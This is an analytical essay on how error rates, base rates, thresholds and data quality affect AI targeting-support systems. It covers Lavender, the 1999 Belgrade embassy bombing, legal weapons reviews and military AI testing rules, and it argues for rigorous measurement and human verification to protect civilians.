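Real systems combine far more signs than this, in more complicated ways, to produce a score. Someone then has to choose a threshold, the score above which the software flags a person as a target. The data don't determine where to set the threshold, and setting it lower puts more people on the list.

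A score of 80 out of 100 may mean only that a person resembles known fighters more closely than someone who scores 70 does. It does not necessarily mean that 80% of the people with that score are fighters. To find out what percentage are, testers have to take a group of people who scored about 80 and establish from other evidence how many of them are fighters.

### What "90% accurate" can mean

If a vendor tells a commander that a system is 90% accurate, the figure could mean several things. It could mean that nine in ten of the people the system flags are fighters, or that the system flags nine in ten of the fighters, which does not measure how many civilians it also flags. It could also mean that the system correctly clears nine in ten civilians, or that it is right about nine in ten of all the people it examines.

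Statisticians distinguish two of these error rates. The false-positive rate is the share of civilians examined whom the system wrongly flags. The false-discovery rate is the share of people flagged who are civilians. The numerator, the number of civilians wrongly flagged, is the same for both rates, but the denominators are very different.

In a hypothetical territory of 1,000,000 adults, 30,000 are fighters and 970,000 are civilians. A system flags 27,000 of the fighters. If its false-discovery rate is 10%, meaning that 10% of the people it flags are civilians, it has also flagged 3,000 civilians. If instead its false-positive rate is 10%, meaning that it flags 10% of all civilians, it has flagged 97,000 of them, and nearly four in five of the names on its list are wrong. With that false-positive rate, its maker could still truthfully call it "90% accurate" in three senses, because it finds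 90% of the fighters, clears 90% of the civilians and classifies 90% of all adults correctly.

Legal writing does not always distinguish the false-positive rate from the false-discovery rate. Wolf describes his "rate of false positives" as the rate at which non-targets are classified as targets, which sounds like the statisticians' false-positive rate. But his numbers are shares of the people flagged (two wrong out of every ten, for example), so he is using the false-discovery rate. This does not affect his legal argument. However, a staff officer who reads a 1% false-positive rate from a technical test report in Wolf's sense will expect one in a hundred flagged names to be wrong, when the actual share may be one in four.

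### Why a small error rate can spoil a list

The one-in-four figure comes from the same territory. In this comparison, two systems each flag 27,000 of the 30,000 fighters, but one has a false-positive rate of 1% and the other 5%.

| | 1% false-positive rate | 5% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fighters flagged | 27,000 | 27,000 |
| Civilians flagged | 9,700 | 48,500 |
| Share of flags that are right | 73.6% | 35.8% |
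| Share right after reviewers reject half of the wrong flags | 84.8% | 52.7% |

Civilians outnumber fighters here by about 32 to 1, so a system that wrongly flags 5% of civilians will flag more civilians than fighters, even if it flags nearly all of the fighters. Almost two-thirds of its flags are wrong, although it classifies about 95% of all adults correctly. A program that never flagged anybody would classify 97% correctly.

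The proportion of fighters in the population, which statisticians call the base rate, matters as much as the software. In a district of the same size with only 3,000 fighters, the 1% system would flag 2,700 fighters and 9,970 civilians. The share of flags that are right would fall from 73.6% to 21.3%, even though both of the system's error rates stay the same. A commander who hears that a system "worked well" elsewhere therefore needs to know how common real targets were there.

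The 5% system is still useful. Before it ran, any given adult had a 3% chance of being a fighter, and a flagged adult has a 35.8% chance, about twelve times as high. That is a good reason for an analyst to open a file but a poor reason to attack, since the person is still probably a civilian and an attack on that basis would not meet even the more modest standards of certainty that scholars have proposed. Wood and colleagues list false positives among the ways in which target-nomination software can lead to mistaken and possibly illegal strikes, and the risk is greatest where a headquarters treats a flag as grounds for an attack instead of a reason to investigate.

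### What another check adds

The bottom row of the table shows the results if human reviewers catch half of the wrong flags and never reject a real fighter. Wolf calls the share of wrong flags that reviewers catch their "detection rate". With a detection rate of 50%, the share of correct flags on the 5% system's list rises to 52.7%, so nearly half of the people left on the list after human review are civilians. Real reviewers also reject some correct flags. If they rejected one in ten, the share of correct flags on the list would fall to about 50%.

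Nobody should assume that people catch 50% of a system's errors, since those who trust a machine too readily may catch far fewer. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) measures what the human contributes in bail hearings by comparing the decisions of a judge alone, a judge who sees a risk-assessment tool's recommendations, and the tool alone. Following the tool alone would have produced substantially more false positives (people who had to post cash bail unnecessarily) than the judge did, especially among non-white arrestees. The difference in false negatives was generally not statistically significant. These numbers do not carry over to targeting, but an armed force could run the same comparison on old files whose true answers it has since learned.

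Independent evidence can improve a list's accuracy much more than a quick review can. Suppose a source with no access to the software's output confirms as fighters 80% of the actual fighters it is asked about and 8% of the civilians. Of the people flagged by the 5% system, it confirms 21,600 fighters and 3,880 civilians. Fighters then make up 84.8% of the people identified by both the software and the source, up from 35.8% of those flagged by the software. This is as accurate as the better system's list after review.

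The gain disappears if the source merely repeats the data behind the flag. A second program that looks for the same patterns in the same phone records will confirm nearly everyone the first program flagged, fighters and civilians alike, so the share who are fighters stays at 35.8%. Most real sources are only partly independent. An informant, for example, may have heard the same rumour that an analyst once typed into the database. It helps to ask what could have led the source to contradict the flag.

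### Where to set the threshold, and what caution costs

A force can nearly always reduce the share of people wrongly flagged as fighters by raising the threshold for flagging someone. In Wolf's example, 99% of the people who show every suspicious sign are fighters, but only half of all fighters show every sign. A commander who acts only on complete matches is wrong about one flagged person in a hundred and misses half of the fighters. If the commander accepts people who show at least 90% of the signs, the software finds more fighters but also flags more civilians.

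When a threshold is relaxed, the added names can be much less accurate than the list as a whole. In the invented territory, the strict threshold would flag 15,000 fighters and about 150 civilians. Suppose that relaxing it brings the totals to 27,000 fighters and 9,700 civilians, as in the 1% column of the table. The whole list is then 73.6% right. But the added names are 12,000 fighters and about 9,550 civilians, so only about 56% of them are right. An officer assessing one of the added names would be wrong to rely on the average for the whole list, let alone on the 99% that held before the change.

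The military side of the trade-off, the number of fighters the software misses, is harder to measure. Testers can estimate how many flags are wrong by investigating a few hundred flagged people, but to estimate how many fighters the software missed, they have to look among the people it did not flag. The 1% system leaves 3,000 fighters among 963,300 unflagged people, so a random sample of 300 would contain about one. So a commander who says that a stricter threshold would let too many fighters escape may well be guessing.

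These rates also matter to Wolf's test of feasibility, which weighs a precaution's benefit to civilians against its military disadvantage. Nobody can estimate the benefit without knowing how often the system errs, so measuring the error rate is the first precaution to consider. Wolf imagines a more complex way of combining the signs that would halve the wrong flags but take longer and need more computing. If two flags in ten are wrong, the change keeps ten civilians off the list for every hundred people flagged. If one in a hundred is wrong, it keeps one civilian off for every two hundred. The law may therefore require the change for the worse system and not for the better one. The same comparison can determine whether to use software at all when a slower method that relies only on people would make fewer mistakes, though Wolf adds that there is no inherent reason why such a method must make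 fewer.

However, an error rate per hundred flags can obscure the total number of errors. A headquarters that works through 40,000 flags with the better system still has 400 civilians on its list, and halving the error rate would remove 200 of them. Developing a better formula costs little more for a long list than for a short one, so a force that nominates targets in bulk has a weaker excuse for not developing it.

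Wolf argues that cost cannot excuse an attack that breaches the rules on distinction or proportionality. If an attack breaches neither, someone has to decide whether cost or benefit prevails. He does not say how many hours of analysts' time a civilian life is worth, and it is hard to see how anyone could.

### Can a number settle a legal question?

In *The erosion of humane judgement in targeting* (2026), Dorsey argues that heavy reliance on computational models can displace the contextual judgement that proportionality requires, and may make civilian harm seem normal. She traces this reliance to the Vietnam War, when US forces used the Hamlet Evaluation System to score their progress village by village. The inputs were subjective and people manipulated some of them, so the scores did not reflect actual conditions in the villages.

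A more recent example is the "non-combatant casualty cut-off value", which US forces introduced in 2011. It set the number of expected civilian deaths above which a commander needed approval from higher up. It was never meant to imply that any smaller number was lawful, but Dorsey worries that it had that effect, because once a headquarters has a cut-off of ten, nine starts to look acceptable. The Pentagon had dropped these values from its doctrine by 2018. Taylor Woodcock reaches a similar view of software in an article summarised in the Asser Institute's *The influence of AI decision support systems on legal assessments* (2023), concluding that current systems cannot make the qualitative, value-laden judgements that proportionality requires.

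Both write mainly about proportionality, where no common unit exists for comparing dead civilians with a destroyed rocket launcher. The number of civilians on a target list, by contrast, has a true value, even if nobody knows it, and a commander does not exercise better judgement by refusing to estimate it. Dorsey's objection is therefore no reason to leave a system's errors uncounted, and she herself wants the people who design and deploy these systems to understand their error tendencies.

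The objection is stronger against how people use the count. An attack kills a particular person, while the rate describes the whole list. Suppose that 73.6% of flags are right and that one man's file notes that he is a hospital porter who bought his phone second-hand last month. The rate for the list is still 73.6%, but it is no longer a sensible estimate for him, and a commander who relies on it has ignored the best evidence in the file. Even an excellent proxy, such as a uniform in a conventional war, is good only until something about the individual points the other way. Busy staff who see a reassuring average are also tempted to stop opening the files, and would then miss the note about the phone.

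### Lavender

Most of what is publicly known about Lavender's performance comes from Yuval Abraham's article in *+972 Magazine*. The AI Incident Database's *‘Lavender’* (2024) reproduces nearly all of it. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told Abraham that the software learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then looked for those characteristics in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. Its ratings reportedly ran from 1 to 100. At its peak it marked about 37,000 people as potential targets.

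Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) cites a February 2023 talk in which the head of data science at Unit 8200, Israel's signals-intelligence unit, discussed a tool that Human Rights Watch believes to be Lavender or another tool built on the same technology. The tool used "positive unlabeled learning", in which developers train a model on confirmed members of a group and many people whose status nobody has established. Human Rights Watch says that the process relies largely on guesswork. That seems harsh, because the method can work well if someone tests the results properly. But it makes testing harder, because developers who have no set of confirmed civilians cannot directly count how many civilians the software flags.

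According to the officers, about two weeks into the war intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had selected, and found that it had correctly identified their affiliation with Hamas 90% of the time. The army then approved sweeping use of the system. Because the sample included only people Lavender had selected, the reported 10% error rate is a false-discovery rate. In the invented territory, it would correspond to a false-positive rate of about 0.3%, far better than either system in the table.

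Sampling error probably did not distort the 90% figure much. With 300 people in the sample, the margin of error would be three to four percentage points either way. The larger uncertainty is what the staff counted as a correct answer. Affiliation with Hamas is broader than membership of its military wing, and an officer who had worked with the data scientists said that they used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers in the training data. If the people checking the sample used the term equally loosely, some of the "correct" 90% were civilians under the law. The checkers may also have relied on the same phone records that had misled the software, in which case they would have repeated its mistakes.

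The evidence does not support applying the 10% error rate to all 37,000 names and concluding that the list contained 3,700 civilians. One senior officer, B., said that the total depended on "where you set the bar", and that on days when eligible targets ran out, "we attacked at a lower threshold". At times, he said, a broader definition brought in police officers and civil defence staff. An error rate measured at one threshold does not hold at a lower one, and the added names are likely to be wrong more often than those in the sample. If the 37,000 came from a lower threshold, the true number of civilians could be well above 3,700.

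The human check reportedly did little to correct this. B. spent about 20 seconds on each target, confirming that the person was a man, often by listening to the voice. A model that has learned from male fighters will mostly flag men, so this check would remove few of its wrong flags. If men made up 90% of the wrong flags, the check would raise the share of correct flags on the 5% system's list only from 35.8% to 38.2%. Even if the wrong flags were divided equally between men and women, it would remove only half of them. B. also said that most of Lavender's mistakes arose when a fighter had passed his phone to a son, a brother or some other man. Listening for a male voice would not catch these mistakes.

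Locating the person adds more errors. If a list is 90% right and a tracking tool such as "Where's Daddy?" finds the right person 90% of the time, the two steps together succeed only 81% of the time, assuming their errors are unrelated. Nobody has published an error rate for the tracking. Human Rights Watch considers phone location too inaccurate to establish that a particular person is in a particular place.

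The Israeli military rejects the central claims. In a statement it last updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) calls Lavender a "general-purpose database" that cross-references existing intelligence. It says that inclusion in the database cannot be the sole basis for treating someone as a target, that an analyst must identify every target and an authorised officer approve it, and that commanders assess each strike individually. In an earlier reply to the *Guardian*, the IDF denied using any AI system that tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist. That denial is hard to reconcile with the officer's statement in the Unit 8200 talk, as quoted by Abraham, that "we rank the results and determine the threshold", though the officer also stressed that people make the final decisions.

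In *Expedient or Reckless?*, Elliott (2024) suggests that both accounts may be largely true, since the military describes the tools' design and the intended process, while the officers describe what happened under pressure. He points to the pace of the early bombing, when the air force reported striking 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours. This supports his general point about haste, but it is weak evidence about Lavender because, by the officers' account, the army did not approve its sweeping use until more than a week later. In a comment under the article, Cox, a former military lawyer, objects that Elliott takes unnamed sources at their word, and says it is equally reasonable to think that the military used the technology to improve its targeting.

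Outsiders cannot work out from the published figures how often Lavender was wrong. The IDF statement gives no error rate. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* notes that nobody can fully judge the reported claims without full access to the military's systems, and Human Rights Watch could not document when or where the tools were used or how far officers combined them with other intelligence. The death toll does not reveal the error rate either. +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians* draws on classified Israeli records, but its figure includes families who died beside a correctly identified fighter and people killed in strikes that may have had nothing to do with Lavender. To calculate the error rate, an investigator would need the sampled files, the definition the staff applied, the threshold in force at the time and every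 later change to it.

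## Deciding whether the data are good enough to deploy a system

Someone has to approve a targeting system before a headquarters can use it, and a useful approval covers one system, one task, one place and a limited time. An image model that finds tanks in open desert in June may be very poor at finding rocket stores in a mountain town in January. The error rate also changes with the threshold, the district and the share of real targets.

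The UK Ministry of Defence directive *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), usually cited as JSP 936, uses the term "operational design domain" for the conditions a system was designed for. Staff must define the approved conditions clearly and keep checking that operations stay within them. When a system passes from its developers to an operational unit, the senior officer responsible for AI in that unit's organisation must understand and accept the risk of using it.

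Much of that risk lies in the data, because a machine-learning model learns its rules from them. The data are hard to examine later. According to Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026), integrated interfaces hide many layers of computation, so operators struggle to question where the data came from or how good they are.

### The Chinese embassy in Belgrade

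The 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, is a well-documented targeting failure caused by bad data, though it involved no AI. In March 1999, CIA officers began to consider bombing the headquarters of the Yugoslav Federal Directorate for Supply and Procurement. They had its street address, Bulevar Umetnosti 2, but needed coordinates for the bombs. According to the CIA director's testimony to Congress, *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing* (Tenet, 1999), an officer worked these out with a land-navigation technique that gives only an approximate position.

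In *State Dept. Report on Accidental Bombing of Chinese Embassy*, the explanation given to Beijing that June, the senior US diplomat Pickering describes the method. The officer took buildings with known addresses about a mile away, drew parallel lines from them to Bulevar Umetnosti, and wrongly assumed that the house numbers ran the same way on both streets. The building the officer picked was the Chinese embassy, about 300 metres from the real headquarters.

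Staff then checked the location against databases of places forces must not hit. The embassy had moved in 1996, but every database still showed it at its old address, about four miles away. American diplomats had visited the new building, the phone book listed it, and a 1997 intelligence report gave the correct address, but nobody entered it in the databases. Reviewers at the US European Command compared the coordinates on the target sheet with those an analyst had put into the database, but this check was circular and could not reveal the original mistake. One intelligence officer suspected the target was the wrong building and telephoned colleagues, but senior commanders never heard about it. On 7 May a B-2 bomber dropped five 2,000-pound bombs on the embassy, killing three Chinese journalists and injuring 20 staff.

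This is the US government's own account, and Chinese officials did not accept that the bombing was an accident. The CIA fired one employee and disciplined six others, according to a news report reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2000).

### How old are the data?

The Belgrade databases had been right until 1996. To see how quickly such a database can become outdated, suppose that it holds 1,000 correctly labelled sites, that each correct label has a 2% chance of becoming wrong each year, and that nobody corrects anything. The expected number of wrong labels after *n* years is 1,000 × (1 − 0.98ⁿ), which is 20 after one year, 96 after five and 183 after ten.

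Even modest maintenance helps a lot. If staff re-check the oldest fifth of the records every year and fix any errors, the number of wrong labels eventually cycles between about 39 and 58. But the assumption of a steady 2% suits peacetime better than war, when families fleeing a bombardment may turn a dozen warehouses into shelters in one weekend.

Staff can check whether the data are out of date by comparing a random sample of the oldest records with recent imagery or reports from the ground. They should judge a record's age by when somebody last observed the site, because the date on the file may change when a clerk corrects a spelling, even if the observation is ten years old.

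Tenet told Congress that nobody can keep databases current for every city in the world. That is surely true, but a force can re-check the few hundred sites it is about to bomb and the buildings around them. He also admitted that database work was often the first to be cut when resources were tight.

A model can also become outdated, even if its training records accurately describe the past. If fighters stop changing phones because they have learned that it attracts attention, a model trained on their old habits will miss them and keep flagging civilians who change phones for ordinary reasons. Engineers call this change "drift". They can detect some of it by comparing recent inputs with the training data, but they need newly confirmed cases to check whether the old signs still indicate fighters.

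### Where did they come from, and are the labels right?

A record of unknown origin may be a guess. The Belgrade target package carried no warning about how the officer had found the location, so later reviewers treated the location as fact. Tenet concluded that anyone who nominates a target in a city should state how confident they are in the location and what evidence supports it.

Staff can check whether data are traceable by picking 50 records at random and trying to trace each to the person or sensor that made the original observation. If they can trace only 30, the other 20 may still be right, but nobody can tell why anyone believed them. JSP 936 requires developers to record the origin of data from collection until the software takes them in. Artificial training images need a separate check, because a model may pick up on features that a human would never notice, such as the way a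 graphics program draws shadows.

A record from a reliable source can also be mislabelled. Lavender's training data reportedly included civil defence workers as "Hamas operatives", which would be such an error. Adding more data labelled the same way would reinforce the error. To find such errors, two analysts can independently relabel a sample using a written legal definition, without seeing the existing labels. If they agree with each other but not with the database, the database is probably wrong. If they keep disagreeing, the definition is too vague for people to apply, and software trained on labels based on it will not do better.

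### Do they fit the people and the place?

Wolf gives an example in which every training record could be accurate. Most of the known fighters in the data belong to ethnic group A, and most of the civilians to group B. The software learns to treat the appearance or dress of group A as a sign of hostility. If a force uses it where the civilians also belong to group A, the software may flag many of them as hostile.

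A test can understate a system's false-positive rate if the mix of civilians in the test data differs from the mix where the system is used. Suppose that the software wrongly flags 4% of group A civilians and 0.5% of group B civilians. If one in ten civilians in the test data belongs to group A, the overall false-positive rate is 0.85%, which may satisfy the testers. If nine in ten belong to group A where the system is used, the rate rises to 3.65%. In a district of 100,000 civilians, the software would then wrongly flag 3,650 people instead of 850.

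Testers can uncover this by calculating the error rate separately for each group and each district, with enough confirmed civilians in every group. Deleting the ethnicity field isn't enough, since surnames, dialect and home villages may also reveal ethnicity. Different terrain also requires separate testing, so a model that learned to recognize missile shelters against pale sand needs another test among farm sheds in wet fields. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) cautions that data from one conflict may be unsuitable for testing a system meant for another.

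Gaps in the data are harder to notice than errors because there is no bad record to find. Tenet explained that analysts built the US databases "to catalog targets not non-targets", so embassies got little attention. A model trained on such a collection may have had thousands of examples of barracks and hardly any of clinics. Testers can list the conditions they expect in a grid (building types, seasons, times of day, damaged and undamaged streets) and count the examples in each cell. If a cell is empty, nobody knows how the system performs in those conditions. Testers should also run the system on new examples of those conditions to see whether it signals uncertainty or assigns the nearest familiar category with high confidence.

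### Are the databases connected, and has anyone tampered with them?

The Belgrade databases failed in two ways. The correct address existed in places not connected to the targeting files, and the files that staff did compare had not been built independently, so they shared a wrong address. Pickering made the second point about the target list and the "no-hit" list. Völkerrechtsblog notes that journalists could similarly identify the school in Minab as civilian from open sources.

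A practical test is to collect 40 changes that certainly happened in the past year, such as a school that opened or a clinic that moved, and look for each one in every database the software uses. If a change appears in none of them, the software is missing a source of information about the outside world. If the same spelling mistake appears in four databases, three of them are probably copies of the fourth.

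Tampering differs from the other faults because an enemy will try to hide it. In "data poisoning", someone alters a model's training data or plants false records in them. In an "evasion" attack, someone changes the trained model's inputs. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, gives the example of altering a school bus so that software classifies it as a military transport. To test for poisoning, a friendly team can plant harmless false records and see whether anyone notices. Engineers can also retrain the model without a suspect source and check which outputs change. These tests catch careless attackers more reliably than patient ones, so a system that learns from social media or paid informants needs tighter limits on its use than one that learns from a force's own sensors.

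### When bad data rule a system out

Most of these faults call for limits on use. A model with no winter data can still work in summer, and one with an outdated map of one city can work in another. Buchan lists conditions that a legal reviewer might impose on a system nobody can fully explain or predict, such as confining it to defensive tasks or stable environments, or requiring direct human control throughout. If such measures are impossible or inadequate, the reviewer may decide that forces cannot lawfully use the system.

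The legal basis for a complete bar is Article 51(4) of AP I, which prohibits indiscriminate attacks. These include attacks by a method that the attacker cannot direct at a specific military objective, or whose effects the attacker cannot limit as the law requires. Wolf argues that an extremely high rate of wrong flags may bring a method within this prohibition, but he counts only the errors that remain after human review. The "method" is the whole procedure, from the software to the order to strike. If half the people on a list are civilians and a headquarters attacks everyone on it, it is very hard to argue that the headquarters is directing its attacks at military objectives. The attacks may be lawful if analysts use the same list only to decide where to send drones and then verify each target properly.

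Human Rights Watch takes a stricter view. It argues that an attacker cannot limit effects it cannot anticipate, so using a poorly understood system against people or objects breaks the rules even if no civilian is harmed. This goes too far as a reading of Article 51(4), at least for decision support, because an untested model may turn out to be accurate and a thorough human check can make its errors harmless. But if the output is to count as evidence for a strike, the duty to verify leads to nearly the same practical result.

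No treaty sets an error rate above which forces may not deploy an AI system, and neither does JSP 936. But JSP 936 does state that some uses of AI will "simply present too much risk" and that forces must not adopt AI in those cases.

### Does the law require a review before deployment?

Article 36 of AP I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. A missile clearly needs such a review, but it is disputed whether software that only advises people does.

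In the book chapter *Article 36*, Klonowska (2022) argues that decision-support software can require legal review. Her criteria include whether an item is integral to military decision-making, has a significant impact on operations and contributes to critical offensive capabilities. Software that nominates targets meets all three. Buchan reaches the same result by counting equipment as a "means" of warfare if it is not itself a weapon but directly affects a force's ability to attack. By that test, Lavender needs a review even though people make the final decision, but software that maps terrain or helps a ship navigate does not.

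The obvious objection is that nearly everything in a headquarters contributes to attacks somehow. The map and the database in Belgrade determined where the bombs fell, but nobody would submit a street map to a weapons review. An ICRC (2022) blog post on cyber operations offers one possible limit, which excludes espionage that only collects information but includes technology that uses the information to cause disruption. Under that limit, a program that stores intercepted calls would not need a review, but one that converts them into a list of people to kill would. Klonowska and Buchan have the better argument for target-nomination tools, though a general data platform such as Maven will be hard to classify because it both stores information and turns it into targets.

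State practice gives limited support to a legal duty to review new weapons. Buchan reports that fewer than 20 countries are known to review them. The United States reviews only weapons and weapon systems, does so as a matter of policy, and denies that Article 36 is customary law. Israel praises legal reviews but has not accepted that it has a duty to conduct them.

Even where a state accepts the duty, a review can go out of date. Buchan would require a new review after a material change, but not continuous review. Retraining a model on data from a new theatre ought to count as a material change, since it can change who is on the list. Buchan also worries that good test results from a system nobody can explain may be "more luck than judgement". A large test on unseen cases largely answers that worry, but it doesn't show how the system will behave in places the test didn't cover.

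A commander must still verify the target even if their state has not reviewed the software. The dispute therefore affects who examines the system and how early more than it affects whether anyone must examine it.

### What US, UK and NATO rules require

The most detailed American rules are in the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101*, which took effect on 9 December 2024. Testers must keep a set of test cases that shares nothing with the training data and includes unfamiliar conditions, and they must not show it to the developers. Programs must supply "data cards" and "model cards", short documents on where the data came from and what the model can and cannot do. Testing must cover data poisoning and evasion. It must also continue after the system enters service, with criteria for when to retest and methods to detect drift.

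The manual leaves out generative AI until test methods mature. That is a large omission now that US commanders use language models to draw up target lists. The older Directive 3000.09 does not fill the gap because it is aimed at autonomy in weapons rather than software that advises people. A Department of Defense (2025) test guidebook still listed that directive as current policy in September 2025.

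Since then the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, has shifted toward faster deployment. In January 2026 its AI strategy set up a Barrier Removal Board that can waive requirements not set by statute. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) lists testing and certification among the "blockers" the board is to tackle. Under the strategy, a main criterion for future purchases is whether forces can deploy new models within 30 days of their public release. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth promised to treat barriers in testing as "operational risks", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

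A rule in the manual may be in force but waived for a particular program, so an American commander should ask for the test report and any waiver. The board cannot waive acts of Congress, including the federal statutes on operational testing that the manual cites. The defence authorisation act for 2026 adds binding requirements for AI cybersecurity and for teams that assess AI (Courtney, 2026, *The AI Acquisition Nexus*).

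Britain's JSP 936 covers every defence project that uses AI, including generative models. It requires separate data for training, testing and final verification, and a separate team to do the verification. Where possible, that team's data should be collected separately, because splitting one dataset into three leaves the same gaps in each part. If AI supports an important or risky decision, a subject expert should check its output. However, the covering note describes the directive as in many ways an "ideal end state" and tells organisations that fall short to understand the risk and plan a route to compliance. The Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) still presented JSP 936 as the ministry's detailed policy. The ministry had committed to reviewing it at least every two years, which made a review due by November 2026.

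NATO's 2021 principles for responsible use of AI commit allies to reliable systems with well-defined uses, and to testing them throughout their life cycles, but leave the test methods to each country. When the British directive, JSP 936, came out, a NATO review board was still developing a certification standard. A multinational headquarters may therefore have a system that one ally has tested thoroughly and another has barely examined. JSP 936 requires UK forces to satisfy themselves that software or data from abroad meets UK policy.

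### The case for a moratorium

Human Rights Watch thinks armed forces are adopting AI systems faster than anyone can test them. In June 2026 it called for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system "as the basis for targeting decisions". It would last until states exclude unreliable or unlawfully gathered data, keep the speed and scale of operations within what users can mentally handle, and require every system to be predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. The group also rejects fielding a system first and withdrawing it if it fails, because the people harmed in the meantime would be test subjects.

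The main argument against barring a system because of poor data is that people without AI also work from bad data. The standard example is NATO's 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which the United States attributed partly to outdated maps. Under JSP 936, the UK Ministry of Defence's directive on AI, if AI replaces a human decision, its backers may argue that the risk is no greater than before. A ban that sent analysts back to a worse method would lead to more civilian deaths.

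The 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade only partly supports the argument that humans err as well. A modern system using the same databases would also have put the embassy in the wrong place, and might have repeated similar mistakes across a whole city before anyone noticed. Human error is a reason to trust a force's software only if the force has measured how people and the software perform on the same outdated data, and armed forces have published hardly any such comparisons.

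The moratorium's effect depends on what "the basis" means. If the phrase means that an AI output alone may not justify an attack, the moratorium adds little to what the duty to verify already requires when a system is untested. If the phrase covers any contribution to targeting, the moratorium would also stop a well-tested tool that warns analysts about an unmarked clinic. The demand for explainability could make the pause permanent, because engineers may never find a way to explain some accurate models in terms a user can follow. The proposal is most convincing for new systems that nobody has tested on local data, and for those the simplest remedy is to refuse approval.

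### A sample approval

Suppose that testers have now examined the image model that labels buildings as weapons stores, using local buildings whose real use they established from other evidence. The figures and places are invented. A commander could sign something like this:

1. This approval covers version 4.2 of the model, at a threshold of 80, for finding possible weapons stores in the River District. It runs from 1 March to 30 May and does not renew automatically.
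2. In February an independent team checked 400 local buildings that the model had flagged and found that 292 (73%) were weapons stores. The team did not measure how many stores the model misses.
3. Analysts may use flags to choose which buildings to watch. They may cite a flag in a strike nomination only beside independent evidence that the building is a military objective.
4. Nobody may use the model in the Old City, where the team found only 12 buildings to test, or on night-time imagery. Nobody may use it to classify people, or treat an unflagged building as empty of civilians.
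5. Before any nomination, analysts must check the building and its neighbours against imagery less than 48 hours old and against the current lists of schools, clinics, shelters and diplomatic premises.
6. Each month the independent team will check 50 randomly chosen flags. About 13 or 14 errors are normal for this model. If the team finds 20 or more, which would seldom happen by chance, use stops until a new test is complete.
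7. Use also stops for a new test if anyone changes the model, the threshold or a data source, if large numbers of civilians move into or out of the district, if there are signs of tampering, or if a strike that relied on a flag hits a civilian building.

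## Noticing doubt during an operation and acting on it

Conditions for stopping the use of a system help only if somebody notices during an operation that one has been met. That person is often junior. An analyst opening a file, a drone operator watching a building or an engineer installing an update may see a problem that the commander cannot. Their response should depend on how far the problem reaches.

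### Signs that an output may be wrong

| Sign | What it first casts doubt on | What would change the scope |
|---|---|---|
| An age warning on the data | One output | The same warning on many files, which suggests that nobody maintains the database |
| Use outside the approved conditions | The class of outputs from the unapproved place, season or sensor | Good results from a test in the new conditions |
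| Conflict with another source | One output, and the other source too | Repeated conflicts of the same kind |
| A run of rejected proposals | The class of outputs that the rejected ones belong to | Rejections with nothing in common, which suggest a fault in the whole system |
| An unexplained change after an update | The whole system since the update | An explanation that limits the change to one class |

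A warning that intelligence is old means only that nobody has checked the building recently, not that it has changed, so a new check usually settles the matter. Skipping that check can be disastrous. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), the Pentagon's target-development platform had built-in alerts about outdated intelligence. Three sources told CNN that officials ignored repeated warnings to re-verify it.

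Use outside the approved conditions tends to happen without anyone deciding on it, for example when the front line moves ten kilometres into the hills or the first snow falls. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, advises commanders to set the time, place and context in which staff may use a system. A boundary drawn on the software's map would be harder to cross by accident than one written in a signed document.

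A conflict between sources can go unnoticed because nobody sees both. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that in 2019 an analyst recorded changes at the Minab site in a digital tool that had no link to the official target database, and that the note never reached commanders. A file with no conflicting report is reassuring only if such a report would have reached the file.

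A run of rejected proposals is a reason for doubt if it would rarely happen by chance. The image model in the sample approval is wrong about 27% of the time. Suppose analysts normally reject the same share of its flags, but one morning they reject nine out of twelve. If the flags were unrelated, this would happen by chance on about one morning in 1,400. A headquarters with fifty such teams would still see it about once a month, so it justifies an investigation but doesn't prove a fault. If seven of the nine rejected buildings have new solar panels on the roof, the doubt extends to every flagged building with solar panels.

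A long run of approvals should raise the same suspicion. If 27% of flags are wrong, twenty flags in a row will all be right only about once in 540 times, so an analyst who has approved twenty in a row has probably stopped checking.

After an update, the number of flags might jump overnight from 40 a day to 75. To find the cause, engineers can run the same images through the old and new versions. If only the new version produces the extra flags, the update caused them. If both do, either the incoming data or the situation on the ground has changed. For example, the enemy may have moved more rockets into the district.

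### Why people miss or ignore the signs

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes two kinds of error caused by automation bias. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the software gave no alert. The paper also cites a review of earlier research that found more of these errors among people whose software was always highly accurate than among people whose software varied in accuracy. An analyst may therefore be less likely to catch a mistake after the software has performed well for three weeks.

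Software can also remove the points at which people used to notice reasons for doubt. The ICRC's *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* describes how one complex system can merge several analyses, each of which once involved a person, into a single output that the user approves or rejects. The user then has to decide whether to trust the whole chain of analyses, which is much harder than judging one photograph. The ICRC adds that people are especially likely to rely too heavily on a machine's output when it fits their expectations.

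Anna Rosalie Greipl gives an example of an output that matches the reviewer's own assumption in the Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025). A tool that looks for threats in the way people walk may flag a civilian with a disability, because the training data included few people who walk like that. A reviewer who also finds the walk suspicious will see nothing to correct. Greipl thinks that more time to review outputs may help but is unlikely to be enough. That seems right, since a reviewer who spends another hour on the same footage with the same assumption will probably reach the same answer.

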